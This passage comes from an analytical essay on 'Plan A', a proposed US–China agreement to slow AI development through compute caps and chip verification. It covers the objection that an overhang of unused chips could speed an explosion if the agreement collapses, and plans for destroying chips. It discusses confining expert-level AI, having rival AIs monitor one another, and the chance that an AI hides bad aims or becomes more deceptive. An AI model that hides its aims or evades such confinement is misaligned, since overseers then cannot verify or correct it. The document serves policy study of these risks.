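Plan A therefore combines a rate limit with a temporary level limit, and it also has a rate limit on inputs. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing the interview, describe a cap that lets computing power double at most once a year. Countries enforce it by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits for computing power. The fivefold annual growth before 2033 is far above that cap, so the cap can apply only from about 2034. Six years of doubling would still multiply computing power by 64.

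Change would still feel fast. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a dividend from the AI economy.

To verify all this, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and the power use of large data centres. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

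Developers would also have to publish their training methods, though not their models' weights, and show a live record of the research on their computers. Kokotajlo prefers a live record to monthly inspections because a developer that had just passed an inspection would know it had a month before the next.

According to the plan, a longer slowdown wouldn't necessarily be safer, because the agreement might not last. Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades before they lapsed, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could also catch up eventually, and better technology will one day let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university computers. Kokotajlo says his team's modelling put the best length for the slowdown at around ten years.

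Each government would gain something by agreeing. China would get access to American research, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession, and the United States would lock in some of its advantage in chips. He suspects that China's leaders now expect to win in the long run and would refuse, but might change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI or realised that they were not catching up. The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

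### Fixed thresholds, forbidden research and a full stop

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an international agreement that relies on fixed compute thresholds. It resembles Aguirre's caps more than Plan A because it aims to prevent superintelligence rather than approach it in steps. A fixed threshold is easier to verify than a moving ceiling on capability, but as software improves, developers can build more capable systems within any compute limit, so the agreement also has to slow research or lower the threshold.

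Nate Soares of MIRI prefers a full shutdown, according to thezvi's collection of reactions. He expects people who use AI for alignment work to settle on wrong answers and continue anyway. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to a shutdown, which would spare society a decade of upheaval. His main objection is that a new government could end the shutdown and leave the world no better prepared than before.

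A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested making a shutdown last by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. Someone who was evidently one of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry was a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter much more if nobody else had advanced AI. The commenter answered that chips mostly wear out after about five years and that the project could not replace them.

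Fist and Khan's proposal for the Institute for Progress would restrict only dangerous research activities. It would give up fewer of AI's benefits than a general cap, but inspectors would have to recognise which activities are dangerous. Kokotajlo gives the example of work that looks like harmless alignment research but trains an AI towards superintelligence. An inspector without expert knowledge might approve it.

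The same commenter illustrated the problem with a story about a small change to training data. An Indian company publishes a method that makes its AI smoother to use, and its regulator approves. Academics sense that the model has also become cleverer, though standard tests don't show it. By the time American officials raise the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Months later there are signs that it makes models more deceptive, but presidents are busy with other crises. The commenter doubted that regulation of this kind could slow software progress by more than a factor of two, and was more confident that governments could control chips and factories. Plan A also depends on regulators making such judgements, because it has to hold software back while hardware grows.

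### The dry tinder objection

That combination creates an overhang. Developers accumulate chips that the agreement bars them from using for rapid self-improvement, and if it collapses, they can use all of them at once. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood.

Davidson starts from the plan's own growth rates. Computing power grows about fivefold a year for three years, which makes it roughly 100 times as large by the start of 2033. It grows by roughly another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes a software explosion about five times as fast. If C is the growth in computing power since 2030, then:

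speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C), or about C^0.7

| When the agreement collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| Start of 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | 14 hours |

For the 2040 row, Davidson chose the middle of the plan's range for growth after 2034. The ends of the range would give speed-ups of about 240 and 1,600 times. The fivefold rule is also an estimate. At its central values, Forethought's model implies a factor of four for each tenfold increase, which would give a speed-up of about 250 times by 2040 and an explosion lasting a day and a half.

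A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take the same time however many chips a developer has. If one month of the year-long explosion consisted of such waiting, the explosion would take 43 days in 2033 and 31 days in 2040, so the second hundredfold increase would hardly matter. This is a strong objection to the figure of 14 hours, but a month would still leave governments very little time.

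The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms if they publish them, and an international consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately use all the forbidden methods. During the 2030s, more countries and companies would also become able to start a fast explosion, and each would have a reason to move first if it suspected that another was about to.

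Whether this makes Plan A a bad idea depends on what would happen without it. Davidson notes that if an explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could add little risk. If a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion and the risk were 10%, the overhang could make things much worse. Let d be the risk of catastrophe without an agreement, h the risk if the agreement holds and b the risk if it collapses. Plan A then reduces the total risk only if:

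chance of collapse < (d − h) / (b − h)

As an illustration, if the risk is 60% without an agreement, 10% if the agreement holds and 80% if it collapses, Plan A is worthwhile as long as the chance of collapse is below 71%. If those risks are instead 10%, 5% and 50%, the chance of collapse has to be below 11%. People who estimate the risks differently can therefore disagree about whether to adopt the plan, even if they agree on every detail of it.

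### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

Plan A acknowledges the overhang and tries to make it removable. New American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could seize or destroy them, and new Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new chips, returning both to roughly where they were before it. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

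Davidson doubts that the threat would work. A country might need days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models and methods elsewhere. It might need days more to act, while the violator sent troops to defend its data centres. A third power would complicate enforcement further. If China could reach European data centres but the United States could not, for example, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

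His greatest doubt is whether a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a violation, since the violator could destroy its chips in return. Under the plan, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much if both returned to the pre-agreement stocks they had set aside. To prevent a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

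Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but it would rely on giving AI systems weapons as a way to control AI, and a false alarm could wreck the economy.

Kokotajlo replies in the interview that destroying chips is meant to be costly, because otherwise governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He thinks they should use ordinary diplomatic pressure against moderately worrying research and destroy chips only over something they fear more than economic ruin. He concedes that they might fail to act. For example, a new American president might accept a company's argument that it could build superintelligence safely, and other countries might doubt it, but not enough to destroy the data centres. He thinks this would still be much better than today's race, because the world would have had several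 years to study the problem, and the other countries would have held back only because the risk seemed fairly low.

The reply is reasonable if governments judge the risk well, but Kokotajlo also says he worries most about regulators approving something dangerous. The overhang makes that mistake more harmful, because nobody would have time to correct it.

Davidson leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which countries ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, developers would have to build the chips before they could use them. Countries could also add chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, but few would agree to destroy chips they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative plan".

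He still sees advantages in letting the number of chips grow. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of existing ones to make safety methods fail. Plentiful chips would also let developers use a safe design that needed ten times as much computing power, such as one that reasons in readable text. Davidson acknowledges that software is also harder than chips to keep away from secret projects.

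The rule that makes the overhang dangerous also suggests that secret projects would be slow. A project with 1.5% of the computing power would progress about 19 times as slowly, so an explosion that took a leading developer a year would take the secret project about 19 years. This fits the paper's estimate of more than a decade. Kokotajlo adds that if a few hidden chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the largest developers could do it in months, and an agreement would be even more urgent.

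Fast detection would help with either arrangement. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in the blog Planned Obsolescence, considers full research transparency the heart of Plan A and thinks it would make rules much easier to write and enforce. When METR studied AI companies, its staff had to justify each question in advance and wait for lawyers to approve the answers. One employee spent three weeks testing a company's systems and wasn't free to tell his manager how it was going. With open research, outsiders could look for problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and rival companies' researchers could report violations immediately.

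Cotra calls such openness "a very tall order", since it would wipe out valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. She expects to have to settle for independent auditors, which would make it harder to know whether to trust the systems. She doesn't address the overhang in this assessment. Openness would enlarge part of it by giving every country the list of forbidden algorithms.

### Raising the limit and ending it

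Raising a shared limit requires the same evidence about oversight as raising one developer's limit, along with proof that no developer has already exceeded the current one. In Plan A, the case for allowing expert-level AI rests on confinement. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and people and AIs keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses. Rival developers could examine the evidence and would have a motive to find its faults.

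Ending the limit requires different evidence because, according to Plan A, confinement probably wouldn't hold a superintelligence. People would need good reason to believe that the system had the right aims. Since a capable AI could hide bad aims, several independent lines of evidence would be more convincing than good behaviour alone. If nobody can produce this evidence by 2040, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

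Kokotajlo would lengthen the pause if alignment were going badly, society were in turmoil or the agreement looked stable. He would consider shortening it if alignment looked very good and the next government had already signalled that it would end the pause. The last condition is risky because it would let a country speed up the schedule by threatening to leave. If a country did threaten to leave, reducing the overhang would be a better response than raising the limit.

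If the parties know how long they need to respond, they can calculate how much overhang they can tolerate. The table uses the AI Futures Project's fivefold rule and assumes that an explosion would take a year with the chips available when the agreement began.

| Shortest explosion that leaves time to respond | Largest safe growth in computing power | Time to reach it at 5 times a year | Time to reach it at 2 times a year |
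|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 times | 7 months | 17 months |
| 3 months | 7.3 times | 15 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 month | 35 times | 2.2 years | 5.1 years |

If countries needed three months to respond, Plan A's early growth in computing power would use up the margin in 15 months. After that, they would have to stop adding chips, show that they could disable the extra ones, or learn to respond faster. They should regularly test their means of disabling chips in working data centres, while a test still costs little. Overseers also need to account for forbidden algorithms. They could keep a list, estimate how much capability the listed algorithms would add in total, and count that amount towards the limit.

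The limit should also end gradually. A schedule of 10% a quarter could rise to 20% and then 40%, with the same minimum wait between steps and a return to the earlier rate if a test went badly. Once developers had worked at full effort for several steps without reaching the limit, it would no longer be slowing them, so removing it would cause no sudden jump. Even then, the measurements and the legal power to restore the limit should remain, because growth that has slowed can speed up again.

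The agreement has to specify what happens if a country leaves. It could require several months' notice, during which inspections would continue and the departing country would disable the chips it has added since joining. If the country refused to comply, the others could withhold new chips and the coded messages that keep its existing ones running.

If one country leaves the schedule, the others should not automatically abandon it. By the same fivefold rule, a country that left with a tenth of the computing power a leading developer had in 2030 would need about five years for an intelligence explosion, which would give the others time to pressure it and negotiate. With ten times that developer's computing power, it would need only about ten weeks. The others would then have to disable its chips within days, before it had gained much of a lead, or decide whether to race as well.
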